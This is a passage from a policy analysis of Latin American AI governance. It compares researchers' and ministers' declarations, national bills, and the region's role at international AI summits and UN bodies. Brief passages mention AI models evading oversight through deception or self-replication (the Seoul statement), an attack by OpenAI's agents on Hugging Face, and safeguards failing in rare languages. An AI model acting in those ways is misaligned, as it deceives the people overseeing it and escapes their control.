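Massare's mistake in treating the Declaration as a reply to the pause letter is easy to understand. He gives only the month for both documents, and by May the letter was famous while the Declaration was not. The Declaration also reads like a reply. Both groups worry about uncontrolled development, and Massare thought the Latin Americans went a little further by adding human rights, culture and sovereignty. Readers who found his article on the website of Luciana Benotti's faculty in Córdoba, which hosts a copy, had little reason to doubt the sequence, because Benotti is one of the signatories the article quotes.

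*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) starts its history of the region's AI governance initiatives with the ministers' Santiago Declaration of October 2023, leaving out the researchers' Montevideo Declaration from seven months earlier. The date of the researchers' text is also easy to mistake because two other documents have similar names. The United Nations commission for the region lists a *Montevideo declaration. Building together in the digital age* (2022), and ministers adopted a *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024) on AI in October 2024.

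Massare's reading may still be right about some signatories. The list seems to have grown after the conference, and someone who signed in April could well have meant it as an answer to Elon Musk. But the declaration could not have been written as an answer to him, because it dates from 10 March, before the pause letter. If it had been written after the letter, leaving out loss of control would have looked like a deliberate rejection of the subject. Given the earlier date, the omission shows only that the subject was not a priority for the authors.

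### A hundred names or two hundred

Vía Libre and Inria Chile put the number of signatories at more than 100, while Khipu counts more than 200. Both figures are minimums, so they don't contradict each other. The signatories describe themselves as "initially" gathered at Khipu, which suggests others could join later. Khipu's figure also comes from a report written after the event. Most likely, about 100 more people signed after the first reports.

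Khipu calls all 200 signatories participants, which would make them up to two-thirds of the audience. That is probably wrong if the list stayed open to new signatures. Even the participants were not a cross-section of the region's researchers. The selection committee favoured applicants from fields such as philosophy, law, linguistics and sociology, and raised the share of women from 28% of applicants to 41% of those accepted. These were sensible ways to broaden a technical conference, but they may also have produced a group more interested in discrimination than the average machine-learning department. The organisers' diversity committee recommended adding Spanish and Portuguese to English at later meetings, since language may have kept some people away.

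Vía Libre's list of prominent supporters includes three foreigners, Stuart Russell, Peter Norvig and Moshe Vardi. Russell, a British computer scientist in California, has argued for years that people could lose control of advanced AI, and he later signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. Paola Ricaurte, the critic of extractivism, also signed the Declaration. She and Russell could both accept its text, but a reader could not tell from it how differently they see the danger.

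A signature can also leave it unclear whom a person speaks for. Norvig worked at Google, but his signature did not commit the company to anything. TEDIC's *Firmantes Declaración de Asunción* (2025) is clearer about this. It lists the signatories to a later statement linked to Fairwork, a project that rates working conditions on digital platforms. Some people sign in a personal capacity, some organisations sign in their own name, and Ricaurte signs as a member of two networks.

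### What the signatories wanted from it

Fernando Schapachnik told Massare that the group drew up the Declaration because, if Latin Americans were going to use AI, they did not want to be "mere consumers or cheap labour". He complained that companies were pushing generative AI on people as though it would solve everything. His explanation does not depend on the pause letter.

He and Benotti nevertheless shared the safety researchers' demand for testing before release. Schapachnik, who compared AI to medicines, also wanted safeguards from the design stage. Benotti contrasted ChatGPT with software for a refrigerator that tells its owner what to buy. She particularly worried about hallucination, in which a chatbot invents a fact and may then add plausible details.

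The two documents differ most in what they would stop:

| | Montevideo Declaration | Pause letter |
|---|---|---|
| What could stop | Deployment of any AI with unacceptable risks | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| For how long | Not specified | At least six months |
| Who would stop it | Not specified | The laboratories, or governments if they refused |

The Declaration covers far more systems, including a crude program that decides who gets a welfare payment. But a power to suspend deployment comes too late if a model causes harm while the company is still training or testing it. The signatories also ask designers to weigh risks from the start, which would cover that stage but would not give anyone the power to halt the work. Schapachnik's comparison with medicines also fails to account for harm before deployment, because a drug stored in a laboratory cannot act on its own.

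By August 2024 Schapachnik was also making a commercial case for regulation. In *Primera reunión informativa sobre proyectos de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), he told Argentine deputies that without rules the country might be unable to export AI or host data centres. He pointed to data-protection law in the European Union, which periodically checks whether other countries protect personal data well enough to receive it freely, a check Argentina had passed again that January.

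The argument is politically shrewd in a country short of export earnings, but the comparison is imperfect. The European Union's AI law applies to companies that sell there and does not approve countries in the same way, so an Argentine firm would have to meet European rules even if Argentina had none of its own. The argument is also in some tension with the Declaration's hope for sovereignty, since Argentina would be regulating partly to satisfy the EU.

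Massare found no immediate political response to the Declaration in May 2023. That September, an Argentine congressional committee recommended a resolution welcoming it (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, *Orden del Día Nº 740*, 2023). The Latin American Parliament (Parlatino), an assembly of legislators from the region, used very similar wording in its *Declaración sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2024). Such a welcome does not commit a legislature to act, and the Argentine text gave no instructions to anyone.

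### Who paid for Khipu

Sponsors covered the full $266,835 cost of the 2023 meeting. The organisers count 20 sponsors, but their figures for each tier add up to 22. About $94,000 went on travel and hotels. Khipu paid the fares of 81 students and 34 researchers and lecturers from Latin America, and charged no registration fee. Speakers from Google, DeepMind, Apple and the Canadian company Cohere gave many of the talks.

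The Montevideo Declaration is lenient toward the industry in some respects, as a suspicious reader might expect from such a conference. The signatories name no company and propose no tax, fine or legal liability. Benotti's own view was stronger than the text she signed. Two months later, she raised the idea of a tax on AI profits.

Sponsorship is only one possible reason, though. A statement that has to satisfy 100 people usually loses its strongest demands, whoever sponsors the event. The power to suspend deployment and the complaint about raw data also did little to serve a technology company's interests. The money probably influenced who could attend more than what they wrote. A student from Asunción with no travel grant would have had to watch the sessions online.

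Fundación Vía Libre was not a neutral observer either. Its president, Beatriz Busaniche, signed the Declaration, and Benotti now leads its AI research. The foundation's account is closer to a press release than to independent reporting, but it is no less useful as evidence of the date.

### Positions since 2023

Khipu held its March 2025 edition in Santiago, the first outside Uruguay. *Khipu 2025* (2025), a participant's account, again describes the event as a place to learn and build a regional community.

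Other Latin American researchers have kept the Declaration's priorities but made them more specific. In a 2026 interview with la diaria, *América Latina enfrenta el riesgo de que otros definan las reglas*, the Mexican governance researcher Berenice Fernández Nieto said the main risks of unregulated AI came from how companies behave. She gave the example of ChatGPT, which was released without the necessary protection for children's data. A month later, civil-society organisations and academic institutions from the region issued *Una gobernanza de la IA justa, soberana e inclusiva* (2026), which calls for technological sovereignty and independent capacity to audit AI. The 2023 signatories had asked for risk criteria without saying who would apply them, and independent auditors would partly fill that gap.

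Gómez (2025), who works at the university that hosted the 2023 meeting, takes a different approach in *Alineación de la Inteligencia Artificial*. He accepts that AI may pose an existential risk and wants people from the global South to help decide what alignment should mean. The Declaration does not rule out this position. But Gómez works in the psychology faculty and deposited the article himself, apparently without peer review, so it is poor evidence of what the engineers elsewhere in the city think.

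## What ministers and legislators have put in writing

In October 2023, within months of the researchers' declaration, ministers and senior officials from 20 countries met in Santiago, Chile, and adapted two passages from it for a declaration of their own. They and their successors adopted three more regional texts by June 2026. Extinction and loss of control don't appear in the available wording and summaries of the four texts. Police facial recognition doesn't appear there either, so these omissions don't show that the ministers were critics of the extinction warnings.

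### Who signed

Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023) lists the Santiago signatories, which range from Brazil and Mexico to Saint Lucia and include governments as far apart politically as Venezuela's and El Salvador's. Chile's science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, hoped the region could join the United Nations' discussions of AI governance as a bloc, which she said would be historic.

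Colombia held the next meeting in Cartagena in August 2024. The *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024), from Colombia's technology ministry, MinTIC, names 17 delegations. Mexico and Venezuela, which had signed in Santiago, are not among them. Cuba entered a reservation about the paragraph thanking international organisations, saying that some of them did not represent every country in the region. Cuba probably meant the Organization of American States and the Inter-American Development Bank.

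The official follow-up to Santiago was held in Uruguay two months after Cartagena. It produced Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades de América Latina y el Caribe's *Declaración de Montevideo* (2024), which has nearly the same name as the researchers' text. The ministers' declaration has no list of signatories, but Diario Digital's *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional* (2024) reports 20 participating countries.

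More than 20 delegations attended the third summit in Santo Domingo on 25 and 26 June 2026, according to TV Santiago's *Participa Cuba en Cumbre Ministerial sobre Ética de la IA* (2026). Not all of them represented sovereign states. EIN Presswire's *Caribbean Voices Shape the Future of Ethical AI at Regional Summit* (2026) mentions Anguilla, a British territory, and Aruba and Curaçao, which belong to the Kingdom of the Netherlands. (A separate "Santo Domingo Ministerial Declaration" from October 2026, which Diario Libre's *República Dominicana liderará el gobierno digital de las Américas hasta 2027* (2026) describes, concerns digital identity and data exchange between governments.)

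### Eight subjects in four texts

| | Santiago, 2023 | Cartagena, 2024 | Montevideo, 2024 | Santo Domingo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Work | Monitor effects, consider protection | Train the workforce | Priority area | Priority area |
| Inequality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sovereignty | "Autonomy and independence" in decisions | Defence of regional interests | "Digital sovereignty" | None |
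| General-purpose models | None | Something to build | None | None |
| Catastrophic harm | None, but "potential threats" | None | None | None |
| Loss of control | None, but human oversight | None | None | None |
| Model evaluation | Impact assessment only | None | None | None |

The last column relies on a summary, OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026), and the Cartagena column relies only on the clauses up to 5.15. "None" is therefore weaker evidence in those two columns than in the others.

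The ministers agree most readily on human rights and inequality, and their language on both hardly changed in three years. They became less ambitious about work. In Santiago they made it a priority to monitor AI's effects on workers and to consider protecting them if necessary. In Cartagena they promised training. The action plan they approved in Montevideo, Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades de América Latina y el Caribe's *Hoja de Ruta de Inteligencia Artificial Ética* (2024), cites an estimate that automation threatens more than 25% of the region's jobs, compared with an average of 14% in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. The plan responds with a framework for teaching people about AI and workshops for government leaders, neither of which would do much for workers who lose their jobs.

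The word "sovereignty" appears only in the Montevideo text, where the ministers also insisted on each country's right to set its own policy. The OECD's summary of the Santo Domingo text does not mention it, but Anne Lemaistre, who directs UNESCO's regional office in Havana, talked in a speech in Santo Domingo about building Latin American digital sovereignty, according to Diario Libre's *República Dominicana aprobará en los próximos días su Código de Ética* (2026).

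Clause 5.5 of the Cartagena text is the only one on advanced general-purpose models. In it, the delegations agreed to share good practice on building such models in Spanish and Portuguese, with data that reflect the region's cultures. The clause does not cover how to test the models. A project such as Latam-GPT could cite it for political support, but not for guidance on checking whether a model gives dangerous instructions.

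On model evaluation, the ministers endorse two assessment methods from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. One measures how ready a country is for AI. The other, an ethical impact assessment, examines how a system may affect people and society. Neither is a capability test of the kind used on frontier models. The ministers also often call for AI that is *segura*, but this does not show whether they support such tests, because the word, like *seguridad*, can refer to either safety or security.

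### "Potential threats"

The Santiago ministers came closest to discussing catastrophe in their second recital (one of the numbered statements before the commitments), where they wrote that the region needed regulation and coordination to mitigate AI's "potential threats". They probably meant the fears they named in the next sentence, about work, privacy, democracy and new inequalities.

Their tenth recital is more open. They wrote that many scenarios are "still unimagined", as at earlier moments in the history of technology, and that it is imperative to anticipate them with the best available evidence, analyse possible scenarios with scientists, and inform the public. An official in Santiago could cite this passage to justify commissioning a study of loss of control, though the later plan for joint work does not include one.

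The Santiago ministers also listed human oversight and decision among their principles, which bears only partly on loss of control. A rule that a person must make the final decision governs what officials may delegate to a machine, but it does not help if the machine acts outside its instructions and nobody can stop it.

### What they copied and what they dropped

The ministers credit the researchers' text of March 2023 in two footnotes to the *Declaración de Santiago*. The Latin American Parliament's (Parlatino) *Declaración* of July 2024 clearly resembles the same text but does not credit it.

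| Researchers, March 2023 | Ministers in Santiago, October 2023 | Latin American Parliament, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Latin Americans should do more than supply raw data and cheap annotation | Copied, with credit | Absent |
| AI should not reinforce stereotypes or deepen inequality | Copied, with credit | Similar wording |
| Higher productivity should bring better jobs and conditions | Monitoring of effects on workers | Similar wording |
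| Sovereignty over AI strategy and regulation | "Autonomy and independence" | Similar wording |
| Power to suspend technologies with unacceptable risks | Absent | Similar wording |

The last row matters most for frontier safety. The ministers adopted the researchers' complaints about the region's position, but not their call for the power to stop a technology. They mentioned regulating before harm occurs, though only as something to balance against innovation while they began analyzing whether new laws were needed.

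The legislators kept the researchers' idea of a power to suspend deployment and slightly widened it. They wanted rules for suspending "systems or technologies" whose dangers are unacceptable, which, read literally, could include a model still in training. They also called autonomous weapons a serious danger to peace and asked for an international convention on AI. They can be bold more easily because the Latin American Parliament's declarations are not binding and its members do not have to fund them.

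In April 2026 the parliament of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, adopted a recommendation titled *Uso ético y responsable de la inteligencia artificial* (Parlamento del MERCOSUR, 2026). Its members write that self-regulation by AI developers has proved insufficient, by the developers' own account. This is a stronger statement than anything in the ministers' texts, and Amodei has since asked for legislation himself. But the members treat AI systems' autonomy as a question of liability. Their example, from a model law by the Latin American Parliament, is whether the manufacturer, the programmer or the owner is responsible when a driverless car causes an accident.

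### Eleven products in twelve months

The Santiago ministers set up a working group, led by Chile, to prepare an intergovernmental AI council for the region. A year later in Montevideo, ministers made the group permanent and put Uruguay in charge, but they no longer mentioned a council. They also decided to hold a summit every year. The next one took place 20 months later, and the OECD's summary again lists an annual summit among the decisions made there. The Dominican Republic chairs the group for 2026 and 2027, according to DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

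The 2024 plan is the best evidence of what the governments meant to do. It contains 11 products, most of them due within 12 months:

- On governance, the group would map existing rules, draft a method for designing new ones and coordinate action against disinformation.
- On work, it would prepare the teaching framework and the workshops for leaders.
- For vulnerable groups, it would write a guide on gender and a regional study of racism in AI for public security.
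- On the environment, it would collect good practice on disasters and conservation, and study the water, electricity and emissions that AI requires.
- On infrastructure, it would study demand for high-performance computing and recommend rules for training data.

None of the 11 items involves testing a model. Large language models come up only because they use a lot of electricity and need powerful computers. The study of racism in public security is the only item that directly addresses what happens to people like Ailton Alves de Sousa in São Paulo.

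It is much less clear what the group finished. According to the OECD, the ministers in Santo Domingo thought the first plan had helped develop regional instruments for governing AI, but its summary does not identify the completed ones. Planned outputs for 2026 and 2027 include a group of specialists on disinformation, a manual for responding to it quickly, an online course on gender, and a standard for data infrastructure. The OECD does not list the study of racism among the outputs, so governments may have completed it or dropped it.

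The process has had some effect outside the summits. A report by Mexico's Cámara de Diputados (2025) describes a meeting of Ibero-American legislators and technology companies on harmonising their rules in line with the 2024 plan. In Santo Domingo, Vice-President Raquel Peña announced that a decree would soon approve a national ethics code for the development, purchase and use of AI in the Dominican public sector. Officials had drafted the code with more than 100 organisations. Such a purchasing rule may affect more people than any of the declarations, because ministries have to follow it when they sign contracts.

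### Who chose ethics

The ministers took their vocabulary from UNESCO's *Recomendación sobre la ética de la inteligencia artificial* (2021), which the agency's 193 member states adopted a year before ChatGPT was released. Its policy areas include data, the environment, gender, culture, education and work. In Santiago the ministers called it a universally accepted framework and copied its principles. The five lines of the 2024 plan also follow the recommendation fairly closely.

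UNESCO also helped with funding and organised the summits with the host governments and CAF, a development bank owned mostly by Latin American and Caribbean states. In Montevideo the ministers thanked UNESCO and CAF for offering to continue as the working group's technical secretariat and to help fund the plan. Gabriela Ramos, then a senior UNESCO official, said in Santiago that both organisations were proud to support the process based on "our" Recommendation.

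The 2024 plan gives some support to the suspicion that Latin American governments simply adopted the priorities of whoever paid for the meeting. Governments chose the 11 products by consultation, but one criterion was whether technical assistance was available. UNESCO has specialists in education and gender, and CAF had already published a guide to designing AI policy. Neither is known for testing whether a model can break into a computer network, so a proposal for such tests would have needed another backer.

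There is also good evidence on the other side. Latin American governments were among those that adopted the Recommendation. The researchers wrote about rights, stereotypes and inequality seven months before the first summit, at a conference with different sponsors. The two regional parliaments chose similar themes. In July 2026 Globethics published a regional position paper that lists the ethics plan and the three official summit declarations among the region's own strengths, alongside its languages and renewable energy.

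Most likely, the governments already cared about these subjects, and the sponsors had more influence over which ones became projects. Britain's AI Security Institute could test this by offering to pay for a regional team that tests frontier models in Spanish and Portuguese. If the ministers still preferred workshops, the choice would clearly be theirs.

### National laws and bills

A government could impose duties on frontier developers through national law. One tool is a compute threshold, which applies a rule to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The European Union, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and requires the developer to test the model and reduce the risks.

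| | Last well-documented step | Compute threshold | Systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Senate passed a general AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies | None known | Yes, in the Senate's version |
| Chile | Lower house passed a government bill in 2025 and sent it to the Senate | None known | None known |
| Peru | AI law of 2023, with detailed regulations in 2025 | None known | None known |
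| Colombia | National AI policy in February 2025; several bills | None known | None known |
| Mexico | Many bills, no general AI law | None known | None known |

The status of bills may have changed during 2026, and the legislatures' records list where each one currently stands. None of the five countries is known to have opened an AI safety institute.

Brazil is the exception on systemic risk. Under the Senate's version of the bill, developers of general-purpose and generative systems that pose such a risk would have to document their tests and deal with foreseeable dangers before release. However, the senators defined systemic risk by its effects on fundamental rights and did not mention computing power or dangerous abilities. A regulator could probably treat help with a biological weapon as a threat to the right to life, but nothing in the definition would prompt it to do so. The duties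 would also come too late to prevent harm during training.

Chile's bill and Peru's regulations classify AI mainly by how people use it. This suits a system that screens job applicants better than a frontier model, which can both write school essays and search for security flaws. Peru also has a newer national strategy for 2026 to 2030, according to a note in the OECD's *Declaración de Santiago para promover una inteligencia artificial ética*, but a strategy coordinates the state's own work and does not by itself bind foreign AI companies.

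### What an omission can prove

The Santiago declaration doesn't mention extinction, but this doesn't show that Brazil and Chile dismissed the danger. Perhaps nobody raised the subject, one government objected, or the drafters thought that "potential threats" covered it or that it belonged at another meeting. Eight days after the Santiago summit, both countries endorsed a declaration at Britain's AI summit that did mention catastrophic harm.

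The Santo Domingo text also can't show how ministers responded to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, because the summit ended about two weeks before it. The meeting of Ibero-American ministers in Madrid on 3 November 2026 is a better test. ABC Color's *Iberoamérica crea una alianza para impulsar una inteligencia artificial propia* (2026) reports that they approved 13 priorities, including safety from the design stage and the prevention of fraud, impersonation and malicious uses. They also launched an alliance to share data, language models and computing power. The report does not mention loss of control. If the full text doesn't either, the summer's incidents had little visible effect on these governments' shared priorities.

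Argentina and Paraguay dissociated themselves from the Madrid agreements, although both had signed in Santiago and attended the Cartagena meeting. Javier Milei was already president when Argentina's delegation went to Cartagena, so a change of government cannot fully explain the country's decision.

The omission from the 2024 plan is more informative than those from the declarations, because a plan commits staff and money. It shows that the working group did not intend to spend that year testing models, but not how likely its members thought a catastrophe was. Their drafts and rejected proposals might show this. Researchers could request them under freedom-of-information laws, which all four host countries have, although officials may refuse to release diplomatic papers.

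## Latin American governments at the AI summits and the United Nations

The content of the AI statements Latin American governments have signed depends heavily on who invited them. The Santiago Declaration, which Chile and Mexico signed in October 2023, does not mention AI escaping human control. Seven months later in Seoul, ministers from both countries endorsed a statement about models that deceive people, get around safeguards and copy themselves without permission. There is no sign that either government had changed its mind in between. UNESCO and CAF had helped organise the Santiago meeting around ethics, whereas Britain and South Korea ran the Seoul meeting and focused on frontier models.

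### Four summits

Britain held the first international AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The table shows which Latin American governments the organisers list under each summit's main texts, and what those governments endorsed on catastrophic risk.

| Summit | Latin American governments | On catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Brazil, Chile | Frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or not |
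| Seoul, leaders, May 2024 | None | Not applicable |
| Seoul, ministers, May 2024 | Chile, Mexico | Severe risks from models that help with chemical or biological weapons, or evade human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Uruguay | Nothing specific; praise for the first two summits' work on safety |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Guatemala, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru | Nothing; a reference to "potential security aspects" |

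Chile is the only country in the region that endorsed a text at all four summits. The lists of endorsing countries don't show who else attended. Brazil is missing from the Seoul ministers' list, for example, which could mean it sent nobody, sent someone too junior to sign, or disliked the wording.

Brazil and Chile signed the Bletchley Declaration at the AI Safety Summit in 2023 without having to rank catastrophe above present harms. The signatories also listed fairness, bias and privacy, and called all of these issues "critically important". They agreed that developers of unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility to test those systems.

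On the first day of the second summit, the AI Seoul Summit (2024), the leaders of ten countries, none of them Latin American, and the European Union adopted a declaration. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which contains the most detailed language on loss of control that any Latin American government has endorsed at these summits. The ministers recognised that a model might evade oversight through manipulation and deception, or replicate and adapt on its own without human approval.

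They also promised to promote outside evaluations of dangerous frontier models developed in their own countries, which requires nothing of Chile and Mexico because nobody trains such models there. They agreed as well to help work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, which could have given the two governments some influence over laboratories they cannot regulate. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit.

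The Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains no thresholds. Its signatories noted the voluntary commitments made in Seoul, then addressed access, jobs, energy and market concentration. Chile was one of nine founders of a platform to support public-interest AI projects. At the AI Impact Summit (2026), governments endorsed a declaration that does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". They recognised "industry-led voluntary measures" for security and took note of several voluntary schemes for sharing tools and computing.

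The warnings disappeared as the number of Latin American endorsers rose from two to ten, but this doesn't show that the newcomers had them removed. The United States and Britain, which are both missing from the Paris list, also endorsed the New Delhi text, and a declaration that asks for little will attract signatures from everywhere. Costa Rica and Guatemala joined only after the summit, too late to change the wording, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* describes the event as a turn from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits, which suited the Indian hosts.

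Governments also go to summits for other reasons. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil combined his trip to New Delhi with a visit to South Korea, and his agenda included critical minerals and a trade agreement between India and Mercosur, as Correio Braziliense (2026) reported. Refusing to endorse India's summit declaration would have fit poorly with that agenda.

### What Lula warned about

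Lula's speech in New Delhi went further than the declaration he endorsed there. Telangana Today's *Lula hails India AI summit, says digital world returns to homeland* (2026) quotes him comparing AI to aviation, the atom, genetic engineering and the space race, all of which could increase collective well-being or "cast shadows upon it". He called algorithms part of a complex power structure and said AI would deepen historical inequalities without collective action.

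The extinction statement also draws on the comparison with the atom, but Lula's main concern in using it was who controls the technology. Planalto's *Mission to India* (2026), the presidency's index of the visit, uses his line "When few control the algorithms, it is not innovation, but domination" as a headline. It also mentions his warning that AI-made disinformation distorts elections and endangers democracy. Lokmat Times' *President Lula highlights need for balanced AI Governance at India Summit* (2026) adds autonomous weapons and exploited labour to his concerns. These dangers are serious, and autonomous weapons could kill many people, but in every case a person or a company is in charge.

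On the day of the speech, Lula also met Sundar Pichai, the head of Google. By Lula's account, they discussed Google's investments in Brazil, Lula's plan to attract data centres, Brazil's AI bill, and the risks of AI for women and girls. Latin American presidents rarely get to question the head of a frontier laboratory, and Lula used the meeting to discuss present harms and investment. A dependency theorist might point out that Lula warned of domination in public while trying to bring the same companies' data centres to Brazil. The two positions are compatible if Brazil can negotiate good terms.

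Lula wanted the United Nations to lead AI governance. In ANBA's *Brazil's Lula calls for UN-led AI governance*, he mentions China's proposal for an international AI organisation focused on developing countries, and the Global Partnership on AI, which began among rich countries, but says that no other forum can replace the UN's universality. This follows from his view that the problem is control of AI by a few, which a forum limited to those few could not solve even if it had the best engineers.

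In September 2026 Lula opened the General Assembly's annual debate, as Brazil's president traditionally does. Pizarro (2026), in *Lula x Trump*, lists AI regulation among the subjects on which Lula and the American president, who spoke next, took different views. Lula was running for re-election, and Exame's *Lula na ONU* (2026) connects his emphasis on sovereignty to American tariffs and sanctions. He used the word "extinction" when discussing threats to wipe out civilisations in the Middle East, in a passage printed in Veja's *Leia a íntegra do discurso do presidente Lula*. Gustavo Petro, then president of Colombia, also spoke of extinction at the Assembly in 2023, in reference to war and the climate. Latin American presidents are willing to talk about the end of humanity, but mostly from causes other than AI.

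Ecuador came closest to an existential warning about AI. In July 2023, at the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, its ambassador called the robotization of conflict an existential challenge that the Council would ignore at its peril. Brazil, also a member that year, was more wary of the setting than of the technology, and its delegate warned that concentrating the discussion in the Council would treat AI too much as a security matter. The objection is partly about power, since Brazil has no veto there and usually no seat. It also has a practical basis, because most countries affected by AI would have been left out of the discussion.

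### Brazil and the BRICS statement

In 2025 Brazil chaired BRICS, a group formed by Brazil, Russia, India and China that South Africa and other countries later joined. Its leaders adopted a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July. According to D'Auria's article *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*, published by the Brazilian presidency of the group, the leaders affirmed every country's right to develop and benefit from AI, whatever its stage of development. They also wanted each country to be able to set its own rules, protect its data and build up its own research.

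Lula told the meeting that AI should not be reserved for a few countries or serve as "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires." The first point was awkward for at least one guest, China, which is one of the two countries that lead the field. The leaders' appeal for fair access makes more sense for Ethiopia than for China, which gains from it as a supplier of cheap models to everyone else.

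D'Auria's summary covers danger only in general terms, as a need to mitigate risks and protect citizens. Each country's right to make its own rules is a harder problem for frontier safety. National rules are sensible for police cameras, but a limit on dangerous models works only if every country able to train one accepts it. If China and the United States each insist on their own rules, Brazil's sovereignty does not protect it from either country's models. The BRICS leaders could have agreed on a common minimum for the most capable models and left the rest to national law, but China would have had to accept a restriction, and Brazil had little to offer in exchange.

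### A panel and a dialogue

Latin Americans helped set up two new UN bodies on AI, an international scientific panel and a policy dialogue among governments. An advisory body appointed by Secretary-General António Guterres in 2023 recommended both. One of its members, the Mexican lawyer Jimena Viveros, describes its work in the Carnegie Council interview *Empoderamiento, propiedad y agencia* (2025). She explains that the members, who came from every region and many disciplines, decided they first needed a common understanding of the facts, which led them to propose the panel. When she spoke in June 2025, the panel was still under discussion, and she credited Spain and Costa Rica with great support for it. The two countries' ambassadors steered the negotiations, and the General Assembly created both bodies that August.

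The panel's 40 members serve as individuals rather than as delegates. They are to summarise the evidence on AI every year without telling governments what to do, somewhat as climate scientists do for the climate talks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments, companies and others, and it cannot impose rules. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, Egriselda López, was one of its co-chairs, as the programme in Globethics' *Fortaleciendo las voces de la sociedad civil de América Latina* (2026) confirms. A co-chair influences the agenda and the summary of the discussion, but has to be more careful than other ambassadors about promoting her own government's views.

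Support in the region was not unanimous. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration the same month, and in November Paraguay dissociated itself from the Ibero-American agreements in Madrid. Paraguay's choices seem to reflect a foreign policy close to Washington's more than a considered view of AI risk.

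Viveros is sceptical about the priorities of the companies that build AI. She pointed out that 2.6 billion people have no steady internet connection and 750 million have no electricity, and said that AI and AGI are completely outside these people's interests, needs or priorities. Her figures are a good argument for spending UN money on cables and power lines, but they are less relevant to Latin America, where most people are online, and they don't show who would suffer in a catastrophe. A family without electricity may have no interest in pathogens designed with the help of AI, but it would have the least chance of reaching a hospital if someone released one.

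The governments at Bletchley commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, a separate scientific effort that deals more directly with frontier models. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, independent experts write it, and an advisory panel of government nominees comments on the drafts. For the January 2025 edition, the nominees included André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho, a computer scientist at the University of São Paulo; Raquel Pezoa from Chile's Federico Santa María Technical University; and José Ramón López Portillo from Mexico. Three of about thirty nominees is a small number, but it roughly matches the region's share of the world's population. The report covers loss of control and biological weapons as well as deepfakes and bias, so these three have had to consider arguments that the region's ministers leave out of their declarations.

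### Thirty organisations write to Geneva

Civil society also prepared for the Dialogue. Globethics, an ethics foundation with a regional office in Argentina, coordinated and edited the position paper *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026), with contributions from 30 organisations and academic institutions in ten Latin American and Caribbean countries and beyond. More than 20 of the organisations met online on 19 June (Globethics, *Bringing Latin America's Voice to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026), and others answered a survey. On 24 June some of them met in Santo Domingo during the ministers' ethics summit.

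The programme for that morning allowed 95 minutes to discuss a finished draft on four large subjects, then ten minutes to conclude and approve it. Eighteen organisations endorsed the final version, including CENIA, the Chilean centre that leads Latam-GPT, and groups from Ecuador, Guatemala and Panama that rarely appear in debates about AI. The paper is good evidence of what these 18 could agree on quickly. Well-known groups such as Derechos Digitales did not endorse it, so it should not be treated as the position of Latin American civil society.

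They make ten main recommendations:

1. Direct international cooperation towards technological sovereignty, with regional computing, independent auditing, training, and UNESCO's method for assessing how ready a country is.
2. Give priority to internet access, changes in work and digital literacy, and pay for them.
3. Recognise linguistic diversity as a digital right and set up a fund for languages with few digital texts.
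4. Guarantee civil society and academia a role in governance, including the power to request an audit when risks are serious.
5. Require transparency, independent audits and human oversight throughout a system's life.
6. Adopt binding international rules and ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI.
7. Ban uses that are incompatible with human rights.
8. Make developers design systems to prevent violence against women and children.
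9. Count water, energy and carbon when judging whether a system is trustworthy.
10. Create a UN special rapporteur on AI and human rights.

### How the paper treats frontier risk

The organisations set out their idea of safe AI in the third of the paper's four parts. They want people to verify that a system is trustworthy where it is in use and throughout its life, by criteria such as privacy, non-discrimination, explainability and human oversight. This is a useful correction to relying on an American benchmark, because a hospital chatbot that performs well in English in Boston may give bad advice in Quechua in Cusco. But a frontier laboratory also has to find out what a model could do before anyone uses it, and the organisations do not mention tests for dangerous abilities.

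The paper ranks the risks explicitly. It says the region attends mainly to harms that have already occurred, "without neglecting the emerging risks of frontier models and agentic systems", and that foresight is necessary about new abilities and about uses that can be either peaceful or harmful. It puts present harms first but, unlike the displacement charge, doesn't claim that attention to frontier risk is a distraction. It also goes further than the ministers' regional texts, judging by their available wording and summaries. The paper was finished days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and one of its detailed recommendations is for human oversight and for accountability rules suited to frontier and agentic systems.

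The paper does not specify what those rules should contain. Its most specific demands on frontier developers are that they report which languages their models cover and help pay for digitising Indigenous and creole languages. A safety researcher should support the first demand. Researchers have found that a model's safeguards sometimes fail when a user makes a dangerous request in a language that was rare in its training data. The ministers in Seoul had already accepted that testing should take account of linguistic diversity, and a team in Lima or Asunción could do such tests better than one in London.

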